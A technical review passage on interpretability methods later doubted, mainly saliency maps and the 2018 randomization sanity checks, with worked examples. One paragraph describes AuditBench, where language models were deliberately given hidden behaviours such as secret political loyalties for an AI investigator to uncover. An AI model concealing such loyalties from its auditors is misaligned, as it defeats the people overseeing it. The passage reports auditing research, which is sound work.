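# Interpretability methods whose reliability was later doubted, from saliency maps to sparse autoencoders

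## What interpretability methods claim and how the claims are tested

Interpretability research tries to explain how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. An interpretability method takes a trained network and returns an explanation, which may be a picture, a score for each word of a sentence, or a list of internal parts. Researchers have proposed many such methods since the early 2010s, and several came into wide use before other researchers found that they showed less than their users believed. The affected methods range from pictures that highlight the important pixels of a photograph to tools that break a language model's internal states into thousands of pieces.

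### Weights, activations, gradients and directions

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in an image. Each layer takes the list from the layer before, multiplies and adds using its own stored numbers, applies some simple nonlinear rule (replacing negative values by zero, for instance) and passes on a new list. The stored numbers are the weights. The lists that a given input produces along the way are the activations. For a network of three layers with input x and output y:

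a₁ = f₁(x), a₂ = f₂(a₁), y = f₃(a₂)

Here each f is one layer with its weights, and a₁ and a₂ are activations. The weights stay the same from one input to the next, while the activations change. A training program sets the weights by adjusting them a little at a time until the outputs fit a large set of examples.

The gradient measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) gives a very simple example, a function of two inputs, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, whose gradient is (w₁, w₂). If w₁ is 3 and w₂ is −1, raising x₁ by 0.01 raises the output by 0.03, and raising x₂ by the same amount lowers it by 0.01. In a deep network, the gradient differs from input to input and holds only for tiny changes around each one, which limits what it can explain. If a network already classifies a photograph as a cat with high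 confidence, a small change in any one pixel may barely affect the output, even though the cat's pixels together determined it.

The activations of one layer can also be treated as a vector, a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the layer. A direction in that space may carry meaning that no single number shows. Suppose a layer has only two numbers, and two sentences of praise produce (2, 1) and (5, 4) while two complaints produce (1, 2) and (4, 5). Neither number alone separates praise from complaint, but subtracting the second from the first gives +1 for praise and −1 for complaint, so the direction (1, −1) carries the sentiment. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that networks store some concepts this way, and that some networks do not store all of them this way. Under the superposition hypothesis,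 a network holds more such directions than it has dimensions.

### Four kinds of claim

People use these ingredients to support four claims, and much of the later trouble came from treating evidence for one claim as evidence for another. The running example here, a language model that refuses harmful requests, comes from *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026).

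One claim is that a certain part of the input mattered, such as the word "explosive" in a request. Attributions are scores that divide responsibility for an output among inputs or internal parts. A saliency map is an attribution shown as a picture, with a score for each pixel. Researchers have also read attention weights as attributions. These weights are the shares, between 0 and 1, that a network gives to different positions when it combines information from them. A gradient-based score measures sensitivity at a single input. Joshi and colleagues point out that it does not show what the model relies on in general.

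A claim about presence, by contrast, is that information about whether the model will refuse a request exists somewhere inside it. Researchers usually test this with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to detect a chosen property. If a probe trained on one layer's activations predicts refusals well, refusal can be decoded from that layer. This does not show that the layer computes refusal or that later layers use the information the probe found. An earlier layer might encode another concept that causes both the activations and the refusal.

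To test whether a component causes a behaviour, a researcher has to change the component and see whether the behaviour changes. Activation patching replaces an activation from one run with the corresponding activation from another and measures the change in output. If the model now answers a prompt it used to refuse, patching that activation affects refusal under the conditions tested. Patching other components might have the same effect, and the effect may disappear on new kinds of prompt.

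The most ambitious claim is that a method has found the units the network computes with. Researchers hoped sparse autoencoders would do this. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rebuilds the first network's activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Good reconstruction shows only that the dictionary is one workable way to describe the activations, and many others may work as well.

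It is hard to measure how often published papers claim more than their evidence supports. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues had language models, under human oversight, compare 185 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them. In 53.5% of cases, the wording allowed a stronger reading than the method supports. Typical examples were presenting a successful probe as proof that the model "encodes" something, or a successful patch as the discovery of "the circuit". Excluding phrases that may be mere convention lowered the figure to 47%. Joshi and colleagues warn against taking either figure as evidence that the findings themselves are unreliable.

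### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the network computes, and plausible if it looks right to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued for separating the two because many papers conflated them. They give the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of the prediction. If the explanation is convincing but wrong about the program, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

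It is easy to produce an explanation like that by accident. Suppose someone tries to explain how a classifier detects herons in photographs, using a tool that is only an edge detector. The tool goes along each row of pixels and marks the places where brightness jumps. A row with the values 20, 20, 20, 180, 180 gets one mark, between the third pixel and the fourth. For a heron standing in flat grey water, the tool produces a crisp outline of the bird, including its beak and legs. A user would naturally conclude that the classifier recognised the heron by its beak and legs, but the tool has no connection to the classifier. Its output would be identical if the classifier went by the colour of the water or guessed at random.

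Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency methods with a plain edge detector on an image classifier and found that the detector's pictures were strikingly similar to those of some popular methods. They warned of confirmation bias, in which a person accepts a saliency map because its outline matches what they think should matter. Since looking more closely at the map cannot correct this bias, they tested whether saliency maps change when random values replace a network's weights or training labels.

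### Tests without an answer key

A record of what the network relied on would settle most disputes about faithfulness, but usually none exists. Developers design the training process, but they don't know what procedure the network learns from it, which is what they want to find out. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, name this as the main obstacle to measuring attribution methods. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgment cannot replace the missing record, since anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Correct labels for the inputs cannot replace it either, because a method should explain a network's mistakes as well as its successes. Researchers have therefore used substitutes, each with its own weakness.

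The easiest test to run is a null control, a case known to lack what the method looks for, so a sound method should find nothing there. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 neuroscience demonstration in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" regions using the standard analysis of the day. The equivalent for a neural network is to run the same method on copies with random weights. If k of B random copies score at least as well as the trained network, the p-value (a measure of how easily chance would give such a result) is (1 + k)/(B + 1). With twenty copies, the p-value is just below the conventional threshold of 0.05 if none of them scores as well as the trained network.

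The choice of comparison can reverse a conclusion. *The Dead Salmons* applies the test to BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, using probes that detect whether a film review is positive. Every layer beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from 100 randomised copies. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) reports that, in a network that designs molecules, probes for drug-likeness scored 0.586 after training and 0.581 on an untrained network. Only the trained network could produce good molecules, so training had changed it in ways the probes did not detect.

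A badly chosen null can make a test too easy to pass. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, rejects the common practice of shuffling a concept's values across the points of a grid. Shuffling makes smooth values jagged, so every smooth concept passes. The study instead compares each network with untrained networks and with networks trained on other equations.

Interventions give more direct evidence, but redundancy can make their results ambiguous. *The Dead Salmons* describes a tiny network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two internal nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. Switching off B doesn't change the network's behaviour, so A alone seems to explain it. Switching off A instead makes B alone seem to explain it. The two explanations are equally small, so preferring the smallest one doesn't decide between them. Forcing A to 1 while the input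 is 0 makes the output 1, which the B-only explanation fails to predict. Forcing B to 1 with the same input rules out the A-only explanation. The designer of this network knew which intervention to try, but finding the right one in a large network is an open problem. Deleting parts of an input has the same difficulty, and Sharkey and colleagues add that such changes can push a model outside its training distribution, where it may behave oddly.

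Some researchers have tested saliency maps on data they altered so that they knew which feature a network must use. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) start from the example of X-ray images in which a timestamp happens to correlate with cancer. A network could use the timestamp or the tissue, and nobody can tell which from its accuracy. To remove this ambiguity, they randomly reassigned the labels of bird photographs, then added a visible change, such as a watermark or a blur, to the pictures in one class only. Only the added change then predicted the label, so a network with near-perfect accuracy had to use it. A correct saliency map should put almost all its score on the altered region, but none of the five methods they tested did so consistently. The best was SHAP, whose scoring rule comes from game theory. It put an average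 of 69% of its score on altered regions that covered 40% of the image.

Internal mechanisms can be tested in the same way. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to contain circuits that the researchers had specified beforehand. Success on these networks may not carry over to ordinary ones, as *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) also notes. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) give good reason for this doubt in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They trained 61 small language models to show harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, using seven training methods and matching the strength of each quirk across methods as closely as they could. Quirks blended into a model's normal training were often harder to find, and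 how well interpretability tools uncovered a quirk still depended heavily on the training method, so a high score may reflect how the quirk was trained into the model.

The remaining substitute sets aside mechanism and tests whether a method helps with a downstream task, one that people can describe and score without mentioning interpretability. The test has to compare the method with simple baselines. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models with hidden behaviours, such as secret political loyalties, and had an AI investigator try to name each model's behaviour. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best added tool, which uses a second model to write varied openings for the target to complete and does not examine the target's internals. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of target.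 Sharkey and colleagues regard fair comparisons of this kind as the highest standard for interpretability tools, and the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes one research team's shift towards measurable tasks.

A useful explanation can still be unfaithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words when a model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model, even though the highlights would not show how it reached its answers.

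### Dead ends and corrections

A failed test is seldom enough to reject a method. Jacovi and Goldberg argued that an explanation is simpler than the network it describes, so it must lose something, and a determined critic will always find an input where the two disagree. They proposed assessing how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input, instead of calling it faithful or unfaithful overall. On that view, a counterexample matters most when it shows that a method fails at what people were using it for.

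Three questions then help to sort the history of a doubted method:

- Do people still use it for its original claim?
- Do later methods reuse its mathematics?
- Do researchers reuse the test that exposed it?

A method is a dead end if the answers to all three questions are no. Otherwise, people kept or corrected something from it. The answers can easily differ, because a method's mathematics may be sound while people's interpretation of it is wrong. For example, a gradient measures local sensitivity exactly, even if the picture drawn from it misleads a doctor. The third question is the easiest to answer yes to, since a good test can remain useful after people stop using the method. A method that gets a yes only on that question has provided a way to catch errors but no explanation of a network.

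## Saliency maps and the randomization tests of 2018

Saliency maps came into wide use with image classifiers, networks that take a photograph and return a score for each class, such as "cat" or "fireboat". In the formulas below, x is the list of pixel values and S(x) is the score for the class being explained. Nearly all the methods in this section build on the gradient of S.

### From gradients to contributions

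Close to any one image, a deep network behaves almost like a linear classifier whose weights are the gradient. On this reasoning Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, scored each pixel by the size of its gradient, taking the largest of the three colour channels:

M(pixel) = max over colours of |∂S/∂x(pixel, colour)|

Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all these numbers in a single backward pass through the network. Simonyan and colleagues expected the highest-scoring pixels to lie on the object, and entered a method based on the maps in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, where programs had to draw boxes around objects. Their network had learned only from class labels. The method used colour segmentation to extend the highlighted area to the rest of the object, and had an error of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner,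 which had also learned from object locations. The result is respectable evidence that the maps can help locate objects, but it doesn't show what the network relied on.

Gradient maps also look noisy, with bright specks scattered over the picture, and they miss inputs whose effect has levelled off, or "saturated". *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates saturation with f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. As x goes from 0 to 1, f rises from 0 to 1, and then it stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is therefore 0, so x gets no credit for an output that it alone produced.

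One modification is to multiply the gradient by the input:

E(x) = x × ∂S/∂x, pixel by pixel

In a linear model with no constant term, multiplying the gradient by the input splits the score exactly into the contributions of the inputs. In a deep network, it estimates how much the score would fall if someone set the pixel to zero. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) reported in *Not Just A Black Box* that the multiplication improves the maps substantially, but they preferred their own method, DeepLIFT, which compares each activation with its value on a reference input. Multiplication doesn't fix saturation, since a zero gradient stays zero. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) also warned in *SmoothGrad* that an edge between black and white in the photograph can appear in the product even where the gradient has no edge. If black has the value 0, the pixels of a black ball on a white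 background are always zero in the map.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, does not obviously involve gradients. It starts with the score at the output and hands it back one layer at a time, aiming to keep the total the same. Suppose neuron i has activation xᵢ and sends zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ to neuron j in the next layer, where zⱼ is the sum of everything j receives. Then i gets back this share of j's relevance Rⱼ:

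R(i←j) = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

The relevance of i is the sum of its shares from all the neurons it feeds. If an output neuron receives 6 from one input and −2 from another, its score is 4, and the two inputs get 6 and −2. The shares become enormous when zⱼ is close to zero, so Bach and colleagues give two alternatives. The ε-rule moves the denominator away from zero by a small constant ε, at the price of losing some relevance. The αβ-rule treats positive and negative contributions separately:

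R(i←j) = (α × zᵢⱼ⁺/zⱼ⁺ + β × zᵢⱼ⁻/zⱼ⁻) × Rⱼ, with α + β = 1

Shrikumar and colleagues showed that the basic rule is gradient times input in disguise, provided that the network is piecewise linear (as ReLU networks are) and that the denominators include the constants that neurons add to their inputs. Take a path from input i through neuron j to output k, and start with the output's activation xₖ as the relevance. The share that comes back along this path is

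(xᵢwᵢⱼ / xⱼ) × (xⱼwⱼₖ / xₖ) × xₖ = xᵢ × wᵢⱼwⱼₖ

The activations xⱼ and xₖ cancel, leaving the input times the gradient along that path. Adding up the paths gives gradient times input, so any doubt about gradient times input also applies to this form of LRP.

### Integrated gradients by hand

Sundararajan and colleagues dealt with saturation by collecting gradients along the way to the image. They chose a baseline x′, usually a black image, and averaged the gradient over the straight line from x′ to x:

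IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

A two-input version of their saturation example is f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − 2x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The output is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. The function is flat at the input, so the plain gradient and gradient times input both give (0, 0).

Points on the line have the form (t, t), where f = 1 − ReLU(1 − 3t). The gradient is (1, 2) until t = 1/3, where f stops rising, and (0, 0) after that. The average gradient over the whole line is (1/3, 2/3). Each input changed by 1, so these averages are also the scores. They sum to 1, which is the change in output.

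Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness and prove it for networks built from standard components. In practice, a program approximates the integral by averaging over 20 to 300 points, and checking the sum is a convenient way to tell whether it has used enough points.

Completeness does not determine how to divide the credit, though. Take the function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of two numbers, at the input (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives x₁ the whole output of 1, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the line from (0, 0) to the input. Another method switches the inputs on one at a time and averages over the possible orders. Whichever input comes last raises the minimum from 0 to 1, so each gets 1/2. Both sets of attributions add up to 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that it is "somewhat subjective" to prefer one. The baseline is also a choice.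 They note that an image of pure noise contains no objects, just like a black image, but that the black one may give cleaner pictures of edges.

SmoothGrad, the method of Smilkov and colleagues, addresses the noise. They found that a pixel's gradient can swing sharply between two images that look identical to a person, so they averaged the maps of N copies of the image, each with fresh random noise gᵢ:

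E_SG(x) = (1/N) × Σ E(x + gᵢ)

E can be the plain gradient or another gradient-based map. Noise of 10 to 20% of the brightness range gave the best-looking results, and using more than 50 copies made little further visible difference.

### Guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, changed the backward pass itself. On its way from the score to the pixels, the gradient signal has to pass every ReLU in the network. Ordinary backpropagation lets the signal through wherever the neuron was active on the forward pass. An earlier method, the deconvnet, lets it through wherever the signal is positive. Guided backpropagation requires both, so it removes every negative signal at every ReLU:

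| Neuron's activation | Signal arriving from above | Plain gradient passes on | Deconvnet passes on | Guided backpropagation passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Springenberg and colleagues acknowledged that the result is not a true gradient, but they argued that the method "produces sharper visualizations of descriptive image regions" than earlier methods.

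Grad-CAM works further up in the network. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights over its input, and each grid produces a feature map, a coarse picture of where its pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, took the feature maps A₁, A₂, … of the last such layer, averaged the gradient of the score over all positions in each map, and used the averages as weights:

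gₖ = average over positions of ∂S/∂Aₖ

Grad-CAM map = ReLU(g₁A₁ + g₂A₂ + …)

A Grad-CAM map has only the resolution of the layer it is computed from, which was 14 by 14 cells in the original experiments. It shows where the evidence for a class lies but not which details mattered, such as a cat's stripes. Guided Grad-CAM adds this detail by multiplying an enlarged Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map.

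### Why people trusted the pictures

The developers of these methods hoped they would help experts judge a model's predictions. Bach and colleagues wrote that an expert could use a heatmap to verify a classification "intuitively". Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that grades diabetic eye disease, and suggested that retina specialists might use the maps to build trust in its predictions and to decide borderline cases.

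Some of the evidence was good. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, and its Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which suggested that it was relying on gender. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. When they retrained the network on images balanced by gender, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%, which supported the suspicion.

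More often, the evidence for a method was how its maps looked. Smilkov and colleagues said they had no ground truth to measure against, so they followed earlier work and judged maps partly by visual coherence, meaning that the highlights fall on the object and not on the background. By that standard, a faithful map of a network that used the background would look bad. Appearance also influenced the choice of method. Selvaraju and colleagues found that crowd workers could tell which of two objects a map was about more often with the deconvnet (53%) than with guided backpropagation (44%), but they built their combined method on guided backpropagation because its maps were less noisy.

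The Grad-CAM paper tested the faithfulness of saliency maps by covering patches of 2,510 images, recording how much the model's score changed, and comparing the changes with the maps. Guided Grad-CAM had the highest rank correlation of the five methods, at 0.261, compared with 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. These correlations are weak, and despite ranking first, guided Grad-CAM failed the randomization tests two years later.

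### Random weights and random labels

Adebayo and colleagues reasoned that a network's weights hold what it has learned, so a map that stays the same when random numbers replace the weights cannot help anyone debug the network. They ran this model-parameter test in two ways. In the cascading version, they randomized the layer nearest the output, then also the one below it, and so on down to the layer nearest the input, making a new map at each step. In the other version, they randomized one layer at a time and left the rest intact, to see which layers a map depended on.

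"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" mainly used Inception v3, a Google image classifier trained on ImageNet, and randomized its weights in 17 steps. It also used two small networks, one with convolutions and one without, on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing).

The data test used only the small networks. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labeled 7, and trained a network until it got more than 95% of the training set right. The network could only memorize the shuffled labels, and it did no better than chance on new images. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a method produces the same map for both networks, that map cannot explain anything about how images relate to their labels.

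To compare two maps they used four measures:

- **Rank correlation with signs:** order the pixels by score in each map and correlate the two orders.
- **Rank correlation without signs:** do the same after dropping the minus signs, so that strong evidence against a class counts like strong evidence for it.
- **Structural similarity (SSIM):** compare brightness, contrast and pattern patch by patch.
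- **Histogram of gradients (HOG):** tally the directions of the edges in each patch and correlate the tallies.

All four similarity scores were within 0.002 of zero when gradient maps of 50 ImageNet images were compared with pure noise, so a high score means that two maps are alike.

### Which methods passed

Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed under both tests, so Adebayo and colleagues counted both methods as passing. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps did not change on any of the networks, however many layers were random. For a network that estimates a child's age in months from an X-ray of the bones, guided backpropagation gave virtually the same picture whether the network was trained or had completely random weights.

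In the data test, the guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat, but they still gave positive scores to most of the digit for the network trained on shuffled labels. A viewer would expect a sound explanation to highlight the digit in this way.

Whether gradient times input and integrated gradients passed the randomization test depended on how the maps were compared. In the maps for a photograph of a junco, a small songbird, the bird's shape was still visible after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomized, so both methods would fail on visual inspection. Rank correlation without signs, SSIM and HOG also showed this similarity. Rank correlation with signs dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, so both methods would pass by that measure alone. On Inception v3, their signed correlation curves coincided with the plain gradient's.

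Adebayo and colleagues traced the discrepancy to the multiplication by the input. They kept an image fixed, multiplied it by two unrelated sets of random numbers, and found that the image's structure dominated the products, especially when much of the image was zero. A row of six pixels is enough to show why. Let the row be 0, 0, 0, 0, 8, 8, and let the random "gradients" of the last two pixels be 1 and −0.5 in one case and −0.75 and 0.25 in the other. The products are

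0, 0, 0, 0, 8, −4

0, 0, 0, 0, −6, 2

The two rows rank the pixels identically when signs are ignored, so their correlation is 1, but it is −1 when signs are included. Over many pixels with random signs, the signed correlation would average out near zero. The zeros stay zero regardless of the network, so the digit or the bird remains visible.

Grad-CAM's pass is also less clear under SSIM. By that measure, its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals after randomization as those of the two methods that failed, which may be because coarse maps share large empty areas. Whether a method passes therefore depends partly on the choice of similarity measure.

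### The comparison with edge detectors

Guided backpropagation and its variants produced the pictures most like an edge detector's, and they were also the least sensitive to randomization. When Adebayo and colleagues blacked out everything in a photograph except its edges, the maps from these methods looked much the same as before. Nie, Zhang and Patel had argued earlier in 2018 that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs its input, and Adebayo and colleagues considered their own results similar.

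"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" uses two very simple models to explain where the edges come from. One is a linear model, S(x) = w·x. Its gradient is w everywhere, so SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, also gives w. Integrated gradients gives (x − x′) × w, where x′ is the baseline input. (The paper includes an extra factor of one half, which would make the scores add up to only half the change in output.) With random weights, the gradient map is therefore white noise, while integrated gradients produces a noisy copy of the photograph, which is recognisable without any training or model-specific information.

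The other model has one convolutional layer. It slides a single 3-by-3 grid of weights over the image, applies a ReLU at every position, and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on the weights and on which of the nine ReLUs around the pixel are active:

∂S/∂x(i, j) = Σ a(i+k, j+l) × w(k, l), with k and l running from −1 to 1

Here a is 1 for an active ReLU and 0 for an inactive one. In a one-dimensional version, each position adds the pixel on its left and half its own pixel, then subtracts the pixel on its right. Suppose brightness jumps from 20 to 180 along a row. Away from the jump, positions in the dark part get 20 + 10 − 20 = 10 and those in the bright part get 180 + 90 − 180 = 90, so all of them are active. The two positions at the jump get 20 + 10 − 180 = −150 and 20 + 90 − 180 = −70, so they are inactive. The gradients of the two pixels before the jump are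 −0.5 and −1, and those of the two after it are 1 and 1.5. Every other pixel, except at the ends of the row, has a gradient of 0.5.

The edge stands out in the map even though the weights are untrained. Different weights would change the numbers in the map, so a gradient can pass the randomization test, but the pattern of active ReLUs would usually still change at the edge. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the convolutional design causes much of the edge-like appearance, and suggested only tentatively that the same holds for deep stacks of layers. They also noted that a map that does not depend on the weights may still contain information about a network's architecture. This might help explain an earlier result of Selvaraju and colleagues, whose crowd workers could pick the more accurate of two networks from guided backpropagation maps alone, since the networks had different architectures.

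### What the reviewers said

The paper appeared at the machine-learning conference NIPS, which published the paper's three reviews (NIPS, 2018). They were less enthusiastic than its later influence might suggest. One reviewer gave it a 7 but would not have argued strongly against rejection. Another rated it "marginally below acceptance" because it relied on impressions when simple measurements were available. The third raised the score to 8 after the authors added more methods and more ImageNet results.

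The reviewers raised several substantial objections. Two doubted the edge argument because networks do process edges, and a one-layer convolutional network is little more than an edge detector, so edges in its map may be a correct explanation. The third reviewer also questioned the data test. The features that help a network classify an image may also help it memorize the image, in which case a faithful map need not change much. The first reviewer noticed that the guided Grad-CAM maps in the submission looked identical, pixel for pixel, to the guided backpropagation maps. They should have differed, because guided Grad-CAM multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map and so must be zero wherever the Grad-CAM map is zero. The published paper still reports no change for guided Grad-CAM under randomization, which is odd because the Grad-CAM map did change. This weakens the case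 against guided Grad-CAM but doesn't affect the one against guided backpropagation.

The first reviewer also wrote that the tests can expose bad explanations but cannot identify good ones. Adebayo and colleagues likewise offered them as checks to run before using a method, not as a verdict on existing methods. Later users have sometimes concluded more from a pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) runs the cascading test on a new kind of image classifier and takes the low similarity as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees", but a map of random specks that changed with every new set of weights would also pass. A failure may also be less conclusive than it looks, according to *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), which reports that the outcome of the model-parameter test depends on the data and the task.

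## The dispute over the randomization tests and the later record of saliency maps

The randomization tests of Adebayo and colleagues showed that some saliency maps hardly respond to a network's weights, but not why. Two mathematical analyses gave reasons, one for guided backpropagation and one for a common form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Neither analysis relies on the similarity measures that critics of the tests later attacked.

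### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) begins with a small convolutional network whose weights are all random. Each filter (a small grid of weights) is active on a patch of the image if the products of its weights and the patch's pixels add up to more than zero. At every patch, guided backpropagation adds up the active filters, each multiplied by the signal from the layer above. The method removes negative signals, so none of these multipliers is negative.

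Of the four filters (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), a two-pixel patch with the values (1, 0) activates only the first two. If both receive a signal of 1, they add up to (2, 0), a brighter copy of the patch. The patch (0, 1) activates (1, 1) and (−1, 1), which add up to (0, 2), also a brighter copy. The plain gradient uses the same active filters but keeps negative signals. With signals of 1 and −1, the first patch gives (1, 1) − (1, −1) = (0, 2), which does not resemble the patch.

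Nie and colleagues proved that, with enough random filters, guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image, whichever class the user asks about, while the plain gradient returns random noise. The effect is so strong in convolutional networks because their filters cover small patches, which are much easier to rebuild than whole images. In one experiment, 64 filters recovered a picture of a cat better than 70,000 neurons each connected to the whole image.

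The proof does not apply directly to trained networks, because their filters are no longer random. Many early filters respond to edges, so flat regions disappear and the map becomes a partial copy of the image. To check this, Nie and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that a trained network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, but the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same.

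### How the later layers drop out

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, studied a wider family of methods that replace the gradient with a different rule. One is the αβ-rule of LRP with α = 1 and β = 0, which passes back only positive contributions. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, this rule gave almost the same map for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel".

1. The shares that one layer hands back form a matrix Z. Its entry in row i and column j is the share of neuron j's relevance that goes to neuron i. Only positive contributions count, so no entry is negative.
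2. The whole backward pass is a product of such matrices, Z₁Z₂…Zₙv. The vector v holds the starting relevance, and it is the only part that depends on the chosen class.
3. The columns of Z₁ span a cone of directions. Every column of Z₁Z₂ is a sum of columns of Z₁ with non-negative weights, so it lies inside that cone. Each further matrix narrows the cone.
4. In the limit the cone shrinks to a single direction c, and the product has rank one, which means that it can be written as cγᵀ for some vector γ. The map is then (γ·v) × c. The class can change only the number γ·v, and this number disappears (apart from its sign) when the program rescales the map for display.

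A two-neuron example shows how fast this happens. Let every layer have the same matrix, with columns (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6), and start with all the relevance on one neuron or all of it on the other:

| Layers passed | Start at (1, 0) | Start at (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.700, 0.300) | (0.400, 0.600) |
| 2 | (0.610, 0.390) | (0.520, 0.480) |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) |

The gap shrinks to three tenths of its size at every layer, so after ten layers it is less than 0.00001.

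The theorem assumes that the matrices converge to a limit with no zero column and no two columns at right angles. Real networks have finitely many layers, so the product of their matrices can only come close to rank one. Sixt and colleagues measured how close by sending pairs of random relevance vectors back through two large image classifiers. For nearly all the modified rules, the two vectors ended in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. The vectors did not converge under the basic LRP rule, because it is equivalent to gradient times input, which involves negative numbers. They did not converge under DeepLIFT either, because it lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that feature, DeepLIFT converged like the rest.

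This proof does not cover guided backpropagation, because its backward pass is not a plain product of matrices. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a theory that covers both cases under weaker assumptions.

Sixt and colleagues suggest that few users noticed the defect because the standard image collections mostly show one object per picture, so users had little reason to compare a map for "cat" with a map for "dog". They also concede that the defect may be harmless in some applications. For example, signs of Alzheimer's disease in a brain scan may consist of local patterns that the early layers already detect.

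They also found a bug in the 2018 code that had kept the maps of guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM identical while the early layers were being randomized. With the bug fixed, the maps change at that stage. The original result therefore holds in a narrower form, in which guided backpropagation depends on the early layers of a network and hardly at all on the late ones.

### Objections to the tests

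Some of the other failures reflect a method's formula more than the gradients it uses. Adebayo and colleagues had already blamed multiplication by the input. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues measured its effect in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (2021) by running the test on integrated gradients with and without the factor (x − x′). Without it, the maps of an image classifier looked random from the third randomized layer onwards, and their structural similarity (SSIM) to the original was almost half that of the full method. However, leaving out the factor means that the scores no longer add up to the change in output.

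On a language model that classifies film reviews, both versions changed as soon as randomization began. Many numbers represent each word, and an explanation program adds up their scores. Kokhlikyan and colleagues think the input's own pattern cancels out in this sum. A method's failure on photographs is therefore weak evidence about how it performs on text.

The choice of task can also decide the outcome. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a correct map should highlight it, but a map of a random network may do so too. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* used tasks that avoid this overlap. In one, half the digits were missing their bottom half, and the network had to identify which ones. In another, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. On these tasks, guided backpropagation gave clearly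 different maps for trained and random networks, and on the paired photographs it highlighted the one that determined the label.

This criticism of the 2018 experiments is fair, but it is compatible with the two mathematical analyses. Training on a new task changes the early layers as well as the late ones, and guided backpropagation responds to early layers. The evidence is also a handful of example maps, much like the evidence people once gave for the methods.

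Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, attacked the scoring. (Five of the six had also worked on the original LRP paper.) For a patch of two maps A and B, SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

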